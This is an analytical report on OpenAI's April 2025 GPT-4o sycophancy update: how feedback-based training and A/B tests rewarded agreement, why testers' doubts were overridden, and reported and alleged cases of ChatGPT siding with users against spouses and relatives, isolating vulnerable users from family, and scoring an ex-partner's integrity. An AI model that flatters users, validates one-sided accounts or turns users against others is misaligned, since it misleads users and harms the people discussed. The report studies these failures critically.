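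That week, Mikhail Parakhin, who had led Microsoft's AI work for its search engine Bing, linked sycophancy to memory in a post on X. He wrote that his team had first planned to let users see and edit the profiles the system kept of them. He said users were "ridiculously sensitive" and protested when told they had "narcissistic tendencies", so the team had to hide the profiles. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn't handle the truth about themselves* quotes his next sentence: "Hence this batch of the extreme sycophancy RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Parakhin added that he had argued with his team about it until they showed him his own profile, which upset him badly.

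The Decoder presents this as the history of ChatGPT's memory feature. Willison, who reproduced the first post, labelled it "talking about Bing", which fits Parakhin's job much better. Bing's chatbot used OpenAI's technology, and Parakhin had worked closely with OpenAI, but Latent Space thought it unclear how far he spoke for the company. His posts are therefore poor evidence about the April update. They also describe a team that trained a model to flatter because users couldn't bear criticism, whereas OpenAI says the effects of its update were unintended.

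They are better evidence of how people react to unflattering descriptions of themselves by software. Users who saw such a profile objected and the developers responded, but a sister described as narcissistic in someone else's profile could not object.

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI's explanation leaves out most of what an outside researcher would need to check it:

- the weight of each reward signal, before and after the update;
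- the nature of the primary reward signal, which could have been a preference model, a grader applying the *Model Spec* or a mixture of several scores;
- the method for turning clicks into a score, the number of clicks, and whether a click on personal advice counted for as much as one on computer code;
- the contents of the "fresher data", and the further changes covered by "among others";
- the results of retraining the model with each change removed in turn.

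The last item would be the most informative, because such a test, which researchers call an ablation, is the usual way to find out which of several changes caused an effect. OpenAI was probably well placed to run one, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its engineers had made many versions of the April model from slightly different recipes. John Pressman, whom Mowshowitz quotes, complained that the post was not detailed enough for readers to tell a slip in deployment from "a five alarm fire".

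Several explanations fit the public evidence. The click signal may have caused nearly all of the problem, as the Times account implies. The changes may have added up roughly as in the worked example, with none of them decisive. Or OpenAI may have trained the model too much on a reward that was only a rough proxy for good advice. In his lecture, Lambert describes an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a model's score on such a proxy kept rising while its score on the target measure peaked and then fell. If the same thing happened to GPT-4o, less training with the same reward weights might have produced a better model.

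Clicks alone do not easily explain the March version. Altman's complaint apparently covered that version too, and OpenAI said it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". If clicks first became a reward in April, something else had already made the earlier version too agreeable. The primary signal is an obvious candidate. It may have limited sycophancy compared with what came later while still somewhat favouring agreement, as preference models trained on human comparisons can. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, publicly available reward models scored agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

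Lambert wrote that a surprising number of well-respected people in the field believed the change was intentional and that OpenAI had withdrawn it only because of the reaction. He disagreed, and said the people who train models' behaviour at the leading companies didn't have keeping users coming back "remotely on their radar". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that how often people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure for its product team by April 2025. Both accounts can be right, since the people who design a reward may have different aims from the people who judge the finished product.

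OpenAI narrowed its many candidates to a handful and tested those on users, who liked HH best. This selection could itself have added to the sycophancy. If the candidates differed in how readily they agreed with people, the users' favourite would tend to be one of the more agreeable models, even if clicks had played no part in the training.

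## Why did testing not stop the release?

Before releasing an update to ChatGPT, OpenAI runs offline and safety evaluations, asks expert staff to try the model by hand, and runs an A/B test. Some of the staff who tried the April update had doubts about it, but it did well on the other tests and OpenAI released it.

### What each check could detect

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI tried only a few candidate versions on users, those that had scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. None of OpenAI's launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, including users' emotional reliance on the model and "mirroring" (presumably a model's habit of reflecting the user's mood or manner), but it had not yet made their work part of the launch process. Results from the offline evaluations, "especially those testing behavior",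 generally looked good. They were little evidence about sycophancy, because a model can get better at mathematics and pleasant conversation while also becoming quicker to take the user's side.

The safety evaluations could block a launch, but most of them concerned direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested the model's answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. The woman whose sister missed her birthday party is neither malicious nor in danger, so a question like hers would probably have fallen outside both groups. OpenAI also had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track overall progress than to block a release. It reserved red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, for potentially frontier models and risky new products. Since it expected the April update to be "fairly subtle", it may well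 have skipped red teaming.

The hands-on testers had the best chance of noticing the problem. OpenAI calls their work "vibe checks" and describes them as experienced model designers who have internalised the *Model Spec*, so they could recognise a breach of its rule against sycophancy without a specific test for it. Some of them said that the model "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the check and found HH too eager to keep a conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Neither source mentions whether anyone on the team asked the model about a quarrel. Testers who invent a quarrel aren't angry at anybody, and may find a reply excessive that a furious user would find fair.

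OpenAI wrote that the small number of users who tried the model in the A/B test seemed to like it. Four employees told the Times that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The A/B test was not fully independent of the training. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also used those ratings as one measure of the result. A model that had learned to earn good ratings by agreeing with people would do well in both training and testing, so the test could confirm that the training had worked as designed but could not show whether OpenAI should have trained the model that way.

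The sources also differ on whether the vibe checks came before or after the A/B tests. OpenAI lists them before the A/B tests, which it says come after a model has passed its safety checks. In the Times account, the vibe check came after the A/B test. If the Times is right, the testers were objecting to a version that users had already picked as their favourite, which would have made their doubts harder to press.

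### The launch decision

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers" when the evaluations and A/B results were good. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and a week later said this was "the wrong call". Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that "performance metrics won out over vibes". Neither source names the person who made the decision. OpenAI has not published the A/B results, so outsiders cannot tell how large an advantage in ratings or daily use outweighed the testers' concerns.

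The two accounts conflict on what the testers had reported. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing", and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy.

Both statements could be true if staff discussed sycophancy in the channel but mentioned only tone and style in their formal feedback. The Times account is more specific, and OpenAI's denial covers only what testers flagged "explicitly" during hands-on testing. Most likely, some employees had identified the sycophancy before the release. It is less clear whether the people who approved the launch knew of the discussion. If they did, a test for sycophancy would have addressed only part of the failure, because they already knew that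 staff had identified the problem and gave more weight to the usage figures.

Some staff had apparently warned about relying on users' preferences well before this. According to a Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, quoted by the blogger ziyunli in a post of the same name, ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day. OpenAI turned their choices into a signal for training GPT-4o, a method it called "local user preference optimization" internally. Prerelease versions trained heavily in this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but GPT-4o was a success with users. Engineers kept relying on these signals in later updates, despite warnings from some staff that overusing them could make the model unsafe. The warnings suggest that people inside the company already knew of a gap between what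 users liked and what other tests measured, but they concerned GPT-4o's training in general and don't show that anyone objected to HH on these grounds.

Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. Lambert thinks researchers are especially prone to this mistake because their core skill is improving measurable scores. He argues that with so many scores available, they can easily come to believe that the scores cover everything important. He quotes Amazon founder Jeff Bezos as saying that when data and anecdotes disagree, "the anecdotes are usually right".

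### How an A/B test can count harm as success

An invented example shows why reading the same figures more carefully might not have helped. Suppose 2% of the conversations that users rate are about disputes with another person, and users approve of 70% of the old version's replies on every subject. OpenAI then considers two updates, both slightly better at most tasks, so approval outside disputes rises to 72% for each. In disputes, one update takes the user's side, and approval rises to 80%. The other stays even-handed and is more candid than the old version, which some users dislike, so approval falls to 60%.

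| Conversations | Share | Old version | One-sided update | Even-handed update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 2% | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| Everything else | 98% | 70% | 72% | 72% |
| All | 100% | 70% | 72.16% | 71.76% |

The total for the one-sided update is 0.98 × 72 + 0.02 × 80, or 72.16%. A team that compared this with 70% would see a clear improvement and release the update. Disputes account for only 0.2 points of the 2.16-point gain, so the total gives the team no reason to look at them.

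If the team did break the results down by subject, it could easily detect a rise in approval from 70% to 80% in disputes. By the standard formula, about 300 rated disputes in each group would give an 80% chance of finding it, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. But the rise would look like the update's greatest success, because approval rose five times as much in disputes as elsewhere. To discover the harm, someone would have to read the replies and ask how they might affect the sisters, husbands and colleagues discussed in them, because the results include no data on those people.

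The two updates' overall approval rates are also very close, at 72.16% and 71.76%. Telling them apart with the same reliability would take roughly 200,000 rated conversations in each group. A company that chose the even-handed update would therefore lose very little approval overall. But if it picked the higher number, it would choose the one-sided update, and the small advantage could accumulate if it did this for every release.

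Users may not respond to one-sided advice as strongly as the example assumes, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found some support for the assumption in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two replies to their own prompts. More agreeable replies won more often than less agreeable ones, by 8.6 percentage points overall and by 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In another dataset, with annotators from five countries, less agreeable replies won slightly more often for such claims, by 2.3 points. The datasets differed in their instructions and prompts as well as their raters, but Chatbot Arena is much closer to OpenAI's A/B test because its voters judge replies to their own messages.

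### Why did the public object when test users had approved?

OpenAI's first explanation was that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Warm replies may be pleasant at first, but they become tiresome or suspicious after a week. Goldman enjoyed hearing ChatGPT call her ideas for an outline "amazing" and "a game-changer" until she began to wonder whether it would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate.

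A three-week experiment found little evidence that users generally tire of being agreed with. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal topics with it every other day. Those with the sycophantic chatbot consistently rated their conversations as more helpful than the other chatbot users did, and felt increasingly understood. They also became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral chatbot, an effect that ratings of the chatbot would not show.

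This chatbot was probably subtler than HH, because the researchers gave all three versions the same instructions on tone. It kept no memory of earlier chats. People might still tire of cruder flattery. But the timing in April also counts against a gradual change of opinion, since Altman was already conceding on the day OpenAI finished the rollout that the model "glazes too much".

The question people are asked may matter more than how long they have used a model. In an experiment in *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), users chose between a model's original replies and replies from a retrained version. When asked only for their immediate preference, they favoured the originals. When asked for a preference that took self-discovery into account, they chose the retrained version more often, though not significantly more than half the time. A thumbs-up resembles the immediate preference, while someone who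 posts a complaint has usually thought about the reply for longer.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also attribute the complaints to OpenAI's "most vocal users", whereas most people in an A/B test just go on using the product. Answering questions on Reddit hours after the rollback, Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said that some users had appreciated the outgoing, emoji-filled personality, particularly for brainstorming and design, while others found it off-putting (VentureBeat, 2025).

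A chatbot can do well in an A/B test even when users are split like this. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people talked briefly to all three chatbots without knowing which was which. The sycophantic one was the clear favorite, with 54.6% most wanting to continue with it, but nearly half of the participants preferred something else. If 1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had disliked HH, that would have been five million people.

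The volume of protest is a poor guide to what most users want. Users later protested to keep the same model. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, devoted users objected loudly, although only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, or about 100,000 people, still used it every day, according to Fortune (2026).

Critics also asked the model stranger questions than most test users probably asked. One person mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". VentureBeat mentions another user who said they had obtained an "open endorsement" of terrorism-related ideas. Once people knew that the model flattered, they had a reason to find out how far it would go. Test users had no such reason and would hardly have been alarmed by mild praise for an ordinary email. OpenAI has not published a sample of their prompts, so this difference is likely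 but not documented. Still, this difference and the one between people who complain in public and people who don't are both better explanations than gradual fatigue.

Seeing other people's chats probably also helped users recognize the sycophancy after release. A user who is told that her plan is brilliant can't easily tell that the model praises everyone's plans, but thousands of people reading the same screenshots can. An A/B test doesn't allow this comparison, because each user judges only their own replies.

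### What OpenAI promised to change

The promise most relevant to the April decision was that a model's behaviour could block a launch. OpenAI said this behaviour included hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, and that it would act on proxy measurements or testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under this rule, it could not have dismissed the doubts about HH merely because they were subjective. But the company did not say how serious an impression had to be to block a launch, or who could stop a release over the product team's objections.

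OpenAI also said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and would improve its other offline evaluations and A/B experiments. It gave no details of the new tests. Jang mentioned more granular and objective measures, and future models that could distinguish affirming support from uncritical agreement.

For some updates, OpenAI planned an opt-in "alpha" phase in which users would try a model and comment on it before launch. Comments can reveal problems that clicks can't, and volunteers looking for faults might well have noticed HH's flattery. But a volunteer who was pleased with advice about a husband would have no more reason to report it than any other user.

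Finally, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and to explain their known limitations. This could help users decide how far to trust a new version, if OpenAI had already found the limitation. All of these commitments concerned future releases, so no one could tell whether the company had kept them until those releases came out. Better testing would also not change the training itself. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, told Goldman that fully addressing sycophancy would take "more substantial changes to how models are developed and trained".

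### Could OpenAI have caught it earlier?

Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy". The Times reports that OpenAI was already developing sycophancy tests when it released the HH update, but that its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

Researchers had published such tests too. The 2023 paper *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* cites a 2021 warning about the problem and a set of multiple-choice tests from 2022, in which users first introduce themselves as holding a certain view, for instance on politics. It also found sycophancy in five AI assistants that companies had already released.

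Other researchers could reuse its test questions. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) applied them to models trained on feedback from users, the kind of signal OpenAI added in April. One set has quiz questions with known answers, and researchers measure how much a model's accuracy changes when they add a remark to the question. In the other set, the model comments on an argument, a poem or a mathematical solution. The prompt may include "I wrote the argument" or "I really dislike the argument", and a second model judges whether the feedback has become more positive. The paper used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge.

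OpenAI could have run tests like these at little cost, and the one on feedback might well have caught HH's inflated praise. They would have been less useful for advice about other people, because neither set contains a dispute. But a tester could extend the method to disputes by describing the missed birthday party first as the woman would and then as her sister would, and checking whether the model told each of them that she was right. Adler wondered what a sycophancy test would have shown, and called the lack of one "only part of the story".

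In lawsuits announced in October 2026, eight US states accuse OpenAI of moving from one model release to the next without enough safety testing. The states also present the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI was trying to increase engagement and build dependency (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They have yet to prove these allegations.

Lambert offers the fullest defence. He estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and that nearly all of them were positive for this one. He argues that odd behaviour is common in new models and testers often can't say what is wrong, so it is hard to decide to hold back an update because of a feeling. He finds it "in some ways" impressive that such failures don't happen more often. He still blames OpenAI for making its training more complex faster than it improved its evaluations,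 but thinks the company handled the aftermath very well.

OpenAI deserves credit for reversing the update within days, although the rollback could not help anyone who had already acted on the model's advice. The correction also depended on users noticing the fault, which they did because the flattery was so crude. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat that people were talking about sycophancy because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". A reply that tells a hurt woman she is right about her sister may not seem ridiculous to her, so she has little reason to post it online.

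## What have people reported chatbots saying about partners and relatives?

Few of the posts from late April 2025 concerned anyone besides the user, and none had enough detail to follow a relationship from the first chat to the breakup. Journalists and lawyers have since gathered longer accounts from people who say a chatbot turned a husband, wife or child against them. The fullest reporting on couples is Dupré's *ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages as Spouses Use AI*, published by the technology site Futurism in September 2025. She talked to more than a dozen people who said chatbots had played a key part in ending a marriage or another long relationship. Nearly all were going through a divorce, often with a custody battle. Dupré also reviewed chat logs, records of conversations between spouses, social media posts and court records. Everyone in the article is anonymous.

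### Breakups and divorce

A husband who had been with his wife for almost 15 years told Dupré that they had nearly split up in 2023, reconciled, and then had "two very good years". In the summer of 2025, quarrels they had settled long before came back. He eventually realised that she had been having long conversations with ChatGPT about him and their marriage, by text and aloud through Voice Mode. He described a "feedback loop" in which she entered her complaints, ChatGPT returned them as analysis, and she responded by going further. The marriage fell apart in about four weeks, and he blames ChatGPT.

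The husband says he could see ChatGPT's replies "compounding", which would give him some direct knowledge of what it told his wife. But the replies criticised him, and Dupré does not give her version.

His account of his own ChatGPT use is stronger evidence, because he was the user, he gains nothing by looking foolish, and his lawyer checked the advice within a day. The couple had agreed to divorce and to avoid large purchases until they filed. When his wife made one anyway, he turned to ChatGPT "in rage". Working only from his account, it described her behaviour as manipulative, calculating and reckless, told him that this was a legal problem, and suggested what his lawyer should file. The next day his lawyer told him that the purchase was fine. "I just went down the same spiral," he said. The lawyer's answer settles only the legal point, since his wife had still broken a promise.

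Another man said that his marriage went from healthy to collapsing within days as his wife used ChatGPT more and more. After he moved out, she sent him AI-generated messages that mixed spiritual and therapeutic language, and he wondered whether she had joined a cult. A woman said that her husband quoted ChatGPT when their couples counsellor challenged him, and that he refused to go back after that session. He trusted the counsellor, who had listened to both spouses, less than a chatbot that had probably heard only his side.

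Dupré took these stories to Anna Lembke, who directs addiction medicine at Stanford's medical school. Lembke said empathy and validation are important in therapy, but a good therapist also helps people notice their blind spots and see the other person's perspective. She thought some couples who turned to ChatGPT were becoming more and more locked into their own version of events. She also said chatbot companies' "real agenda" was continued engagement, which OpenAI disputes. Her expertise is in treatment, and it gives her no special knowledge of why OpenAI trained its model as it did.

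Other accounts rest on much less evidence. Al-Sibai reports in *People Are Asking ChatGPT for Relationship Advice and It's Ending in Disaster* that in February 2025 a man wrote to Sammi Caramela, a VICE advice columnist, about his girlfriend, who used ChatGPT as a therapist and later repeated its opinions in their arguments. He seemed more intrigued than upset. Caramela returned to the subject later that year in a VICE column headlined "ChatGPT Dating Advice Is Feeding Delusions and Causing Unnecessary Breakups". Her evidence was mainly a friend who felt that ChatGPT validated her too heavily and a Reddit user who said it had told them to leave their partner. But she also wrote that AI "cannot directly cause a breakup", because the decision belongs to the user.

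The Reddit poster belonged to a forum for people with relationship OCD, a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder that fixates on the sufferer's relationship. Doubts about a partner can be a symptom, so a reply that treats them as insight may make the illness worse. Caramela, who has OCD, noted that ChatGPT might give her harmful advice if she didn't mention her condition. Al-Sibai quotes another forum member as saying that ChatGPT speeds up the cycle because people can question it for hours in search of certainty. The reported advice resembles the "validating doubts" that OpenAI admitted to, but Caramela does not reproduce the chat or say which version of the model gave the advice.

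### Confrontation

Dupré obtained a recording of a married couple, both women, in a moving car with their two young children in the back. The marriage had been in trouble for months, and the woman in the passenger seat had recently asked for an official separation. In the recording, the driver takes out her phone and asks ChatGPT's Voice Mode a series of leading questions about their relationship, telling it to answer as if "a million therapists" were going to weigh in. ChatGPT replies that most marriage therapists would probably consider her wife's responses "unfair and emotionally harmful". It calls the passenger's request not to fight in front of the children "avoidance through boundaries". The passenger tries to interrupt, and at one point begs the driver to watch the road, while the driver murmurs "that's right" and "see?".

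The recording is the best piece of evidence in the investigation because Dupré could hear both the driver's questions and ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT had no survey of therapists to draw on, yet it presented one spouse's complaint as the judgement of the whole profession. The wife was close enough to the phone to be heard but had no part in the exchange. However, the recording does not show that ChatGPT ended the marriage. She had asked for a separation before that drive, and her spouse was the one consulting the chatbot.

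She said that scenes like this happened regularly, and several others told Dupré that they had felt "ganged up on". One man's wife would tell him that, according to ChatGPT, he was not a supportive partner, and would describe what a supportive partner would have done. A woman received "pages and pages" of generated text from her husband, much of it disputing things she had said. She told him that he was asking ChatGPT leading questions and giving it an inaccurate account, but he wasn't open to this. Eventually she asked him to stop sending ChatGPT's text and explain his views in his own words. A Reddit user whose post Betches described complained that his girlfriend took every argument to ChatGPT and came back with "a well constructed argument" about everything he had said or done.

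Therapists have begun to describe the same problem. *Turning to ChatGPT for relationship advice could push couples further apart* (bdnews24.com, 2026), a summary of an article in The Independent, quotes two of them. Elinor Harvey, a psychotherapist, had seen a sharp rise over six months in clients who mentioned AI when discussing their relationships. Steven Buchwald, who manages a counselling practice in Manhattan, warned that asking a chatbot who is right can give temporary reassurance and make it harder to reconcile. He suggested that people ask it what they might be missing. Psychotherapists also told The Independent that quoting a chatbot against a partner makes an argument feel like two against one.

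People who have already decided to leave a partner can also have a chatbot write their criticisms. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, told the Financial Times that when his girlfriend broke up with him, she asked ChatGPT to explain "how awful my behavior was" and gave him the result. He said he didn't think he had been a rat, so it "didn't make me feel too bad".

Dupré's article also describes a more serious confrontation that led to an arrest. A man said his wife had managed her bipolar disorder well for years until she began using ChatGPT, at first for help with writing. She soon stopped sleeping and taking her medication, and talked to the chatbot through the night about spiritual matters. She followed him around the house reading out what it had written about him and their marriage. One evening, when he stepped between her and her elderly mother, she shoved him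 into a door, and police arrested her for domestic violence. Court records confirmed details of the arrest but cannot show what set off the episode. ChatGPT may have triggered it, as her husband believes, but mania can also make people stay up all night and talk without stopping, so the long chats may have been an early sign of the episode.

The most detailed record of a chatbot judging someone comes from a lawsuit that a San Francisco woman filed against OpenAI in April 2026 under the name Jane Doe. According to the *Complaint* (2026) filed by her lawyers, Edelson PC, her former boyfriend had come to believe that he had invented a cure for sleep apnoea. After she ended the relationship, he asked ChatGPT to interpret the breakup, and it wrote dozens of psychological reports about her. One accused her of "gaslighting" and "covert psychological abuse", and called her attempts to get him help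 "weaponized concern". Another gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her 26%. Doe alleges that he sent such material to her friends, family, colleagues and clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026).

When she sued, Doe had no direct access to his chats. Her lawyers relied on the documents he had sent her, his descriptions of his conversations, his emails to OpenAI and changes in his behaviour. They can therefore quote what ChatGPT apparently wrote about her, but not what he asked. He may have requested the scores, or told the model what verdict to reach. Even so, the accusations of a man she had left were not enough to score her integrity to the nearest percentage point.

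Doe could complain to OpenAI because the man had sent her the reports. Most people discussed in this way don't have that advantage. She alleges that OpenAI called her November 2025 complaint "extremely serious and troubling" and then took no action against his account. She also says that an automated system had deactivated the account in August over suspected weapons activity, but that a staff member reviewed the account the next day and judged the deactivation a mistake, and that OpenAI restored it. Police arrested the man in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with making bomb threats and with assault with a deadly weapon.

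OpenAI answered that it was reviewing the filing, had suspended the relevant accounts, and was still improving how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress. Within days a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Doe also wants the court to prohibit diagnostic-style psychological analyses of identifiable people. Such an order would protect people like her whether or not the user is ill, whereas the improvements OpenAI listed all depend on ChatGPT noticing the user's distress.

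### Estrangement from family and friends

The main evidence that ChatGPT distanced people from their relatives also comes from lawsuits. Two legal organisations filed seven in California on 6 November 2025, and one of the organisations, the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), summarised them in a press release. Relatives of users who had died by suicide brought four, and surviving users brought three. All seven plaintiffs allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o in a way that made users emotionally dependent and displaced their human relationships.

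The clearest allegation about relatives is Hannah Madden's. She began using ChatGPT for writing and translation and later asked it about spirituality. It allegedly dismissed her parents as people who had "played roles in a story too small for your soul", and claimed that she really descended from celestial beings. When family and friends had the police check on her, it told her she didn't have to let the officers in. Tech Justice Law's *Madden v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* adds that ChatGPT convinced her that her friends were not real. She ended up in psychiatric care, deep in debt and estranged from her family. Unlike most of the people Dupré interviewed, Madden was the user and can report her own chats directly.

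In other cases, ChatGPT allegedly gave users a reason to dismiss people who were worried about them. Allan Brooks, a Canadian, came to believe he had made a great mathematical discovery. When friends and family noticed his growing paranoia, ChatGPT presented their concern as proof that they could not follow him into "mind-expanding territory". When Jacob Irwin told ChatGPT that his mother had "grounded" him, it answered that he was "in the middle of a cosmic symphony".

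The exchange quoted from Joe Ceccanti's case is milder than the summary of it suggests. He told ChatGPT that his wife, Kate, thought he was being brainwashed, and that "the mirror terrifies her". ChatGPT replied, "Your concern for Kate is valid", and agreed that the mirror could be terrifying. It said nothing hostile about her, but it accepted his explanation that she was afraid of something she didn't understand and didn't raise the possibility that she was right.

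Two of the families allege that ChatGPT drew a suicidal son away from people who might have helped. Zane Shamblin's parents say that it repeatedly encouraged him to ignore his family as his depression deepened, according to the television station KTVZ's website. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine had sued separately in August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that ChatGPT "systematically isolated" him from his loved ones. They also allege that it advised him not to tell them about an earlier suicide attempt, according to an article in Fortune (2025). Such replies would have harmed both the user and his relatives, which is unusual in this subject, so a company that looked only at the user's safety would still have had a reason to stop them.

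OpenAI called the situations in the seven November suits "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings (Fortune, 2025). Responding to the Raines, it called Adam's death a tragedy but denied responsibility for the harm they alleged, according to PolitiFact. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California joined twelve cases, including these eight, into one coordinated proceeding and paused them until a trial judge took over (*Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI had supported the move and the Raines had opposed it. Bernard and Hendrix report that four more people sued in San Francisco on 14 October 2026 and their lawyers expected the new cases to join the same proceeding.

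The plaintiffs' claims about ChatGPT's effects remain allegations. The quotations are more reliable, since the lawyers apparently took many of them from chat records and OpenAI can check them against its own. But lawyers choose the most damaging lines from what may be thousands of messages. Shamblin's last conversation alone runs to 69 pages. So a reader of the press release cannot tell how often ChatGPT encouraged any of these users to talk to their families.

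### People who say it helped

Some users describe the opposite experience. The Week's *How AI chatbots are ending marriages* also cites Jessie Hewitson, who wrote in The i Paper about asking ChatGPT for help with her "marital niggles". She consulted it whenever she or her husband was annoyed with the other, and it softened messages she would otherwise have sent "in a fit of fury". When she forwarded her husband a note it had written during a tense period, he "melted" and sent a loving reply.

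Hewitson used ChatGPT to change what she said to her husband, while the driver used it to get a judgement on her wife. This difference may explain much of the contrast between their stories. A model that adopts the user's aims will help both someone who wants to make peace and someone who wants to win. If so, Hewitson's experience is compatible with a sycophantic model, because what she wanted was also good for her husband.

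A Reddit user quoted in Caramela's first column said that ChatGPT had "call[ed] me out on my bullshit" while also holding the other person accountable. A man told Bustle's *Entering The Chat* that it had helped him avoid old patterns in a ten-month relationship, and that his therapist had said "the exact same thing". His account is more useful because it includes a second opinion. Without one, a user who feels fairly criticised can judge little better than one who feels vindicated whether the model understood the other person.

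*He said, she said, it said* (Michigan Public, 2025) is a first-person account of using ChatGPT as a couple's counsellor. A friend of the writer said that ChatGPT often gave her better advice than her friends or therapist had. The friend used it to weed out dating prospects. Uncompromising advice may suit that purpose, since little is lost when somebody declines a second date. The same advice about a marriage with children could do much more damage if it is wrong.

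None of these people describes leaving an abusive partner with ChatGPT's help. Such cases may well exist, but Dupré was unlikely to hear about them because she was interviewing people who thought a chatbot had helped destroy their relationships. A man whose wife had left him for good reasons might tell her much the same story as a man whose wife had been misled. Dupré acknowledges that some of the relationships may really have been bad and the advice to leave sound. Several interviewees said their partners suddenly accused them of abuse after long sessions with ChatGPT, and they vehemently deny having been abusive. The accusations might have come from the chatbot's exaggerations, or the partners might have found words for abuse they had experienced.

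### Which version of the model were they using?

OpenAI's April update was live for only four or five days. Few of the accounts that can be dated fall within that period.

| Account | Date of the chats | Compared with the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Girlfriend of the man who wrote to VICE | By February 2025 | Before |
| Adam Raine | September 2024 to his death on 11 April 2025 | Before |
| Jacob Irwin | Before he entered psychiatric care, by May 2025 | Possibly overlapping |
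| Allan Brooks | Mathematical chats from May 2025 | After |
| Couple in the "feedback loop" | Summer 2025 | After |
| Zane Shamblin | Last chat in July 2025 | After |
| Jane Doe's former boyfriend | At least July to November 2025 | After |

Shamblin's parents, for example, say in their *Amended Complaint* (2026) that he died on 25 July, almost three months after the rollback. Irwin's case fits the timing best, since he was in hospital by May and may well have been using ChatGPT in late April. But nothing in the summary of his case connects the exchange about his mother to those days.

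The lawyers who asked the Superior Court of California to join the cases wrote that all eight concerned GPT-4o, "the same version" in every case, and harms that "arose in or after April 2025". They had good reason to stress these similarities, because similar cases are easier to join. But OpenAI released several versions under the name GPT-4o, so the name doesn't identify the April update. Raine's parents also say his harmful conversations began months before April.

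Brooks says in his lawsuit that ChatGPT had been a useful tool for more than two years and then changed without warning. He dates the trouble to May, after the rollback, when he also went from asking mainly about recipes and emails to discussing his own mathematical theories. The change in subject, rather than an update, may explain the change in the replies.

Dupré generally says "ChatGPT" without naming a model. Until August 2025 most of her interviewees' partners were probably using GPT-4o, since it was the default, but after that they could have been using GPT-5. Doe's lawyers attribute the reports on her to GPT-4o, although they had no chat logs when they filed and some of the events they describe happened after the default changed.

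Because of their dates, these stories are poor evidence of the April update's effects but better evidence of how ChatGPT behaved after the rollback. If the accounts from that summer are accurate, ChatGPT could still take a user's side against a spouse weeks or months after OpenAI had withdrawn its most sycophantic version. This would be unsurprising if users had gone back to the March version, which Altman had also criticised. The account a man sent to VICE in February suggests that couples were already arguing over ChatGPT's opinions before either update, though he did not say they were one-sided.

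### How much could a chatbot have changed?

Willison linked to Dupré's article and wrote that a chatbot that always takes your side is "catastrophic for relationships". Dupré's interviews show how such a chatbot could make a bad situation worse, but not how often this happens, because she looked for people with this complaint and had no comparable group of couples who didn't use a chatbot.

ChatGPT has so many users that some are certain to consult it during a divorce. In April 2025, 500 million people used it each week. Suppose that one in a thousand of them ends a marriage or other long relationship in a given year, and that one in ten of those discusses it with ChatGPT. Then 50,000 people a year would consult it while their relationship was ending, even if its advice never changed anyone's mind. A reporter could find a dozen of their former partners without much trouble. These rates are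 invented, but much lower ones would lead to the same conclusion.

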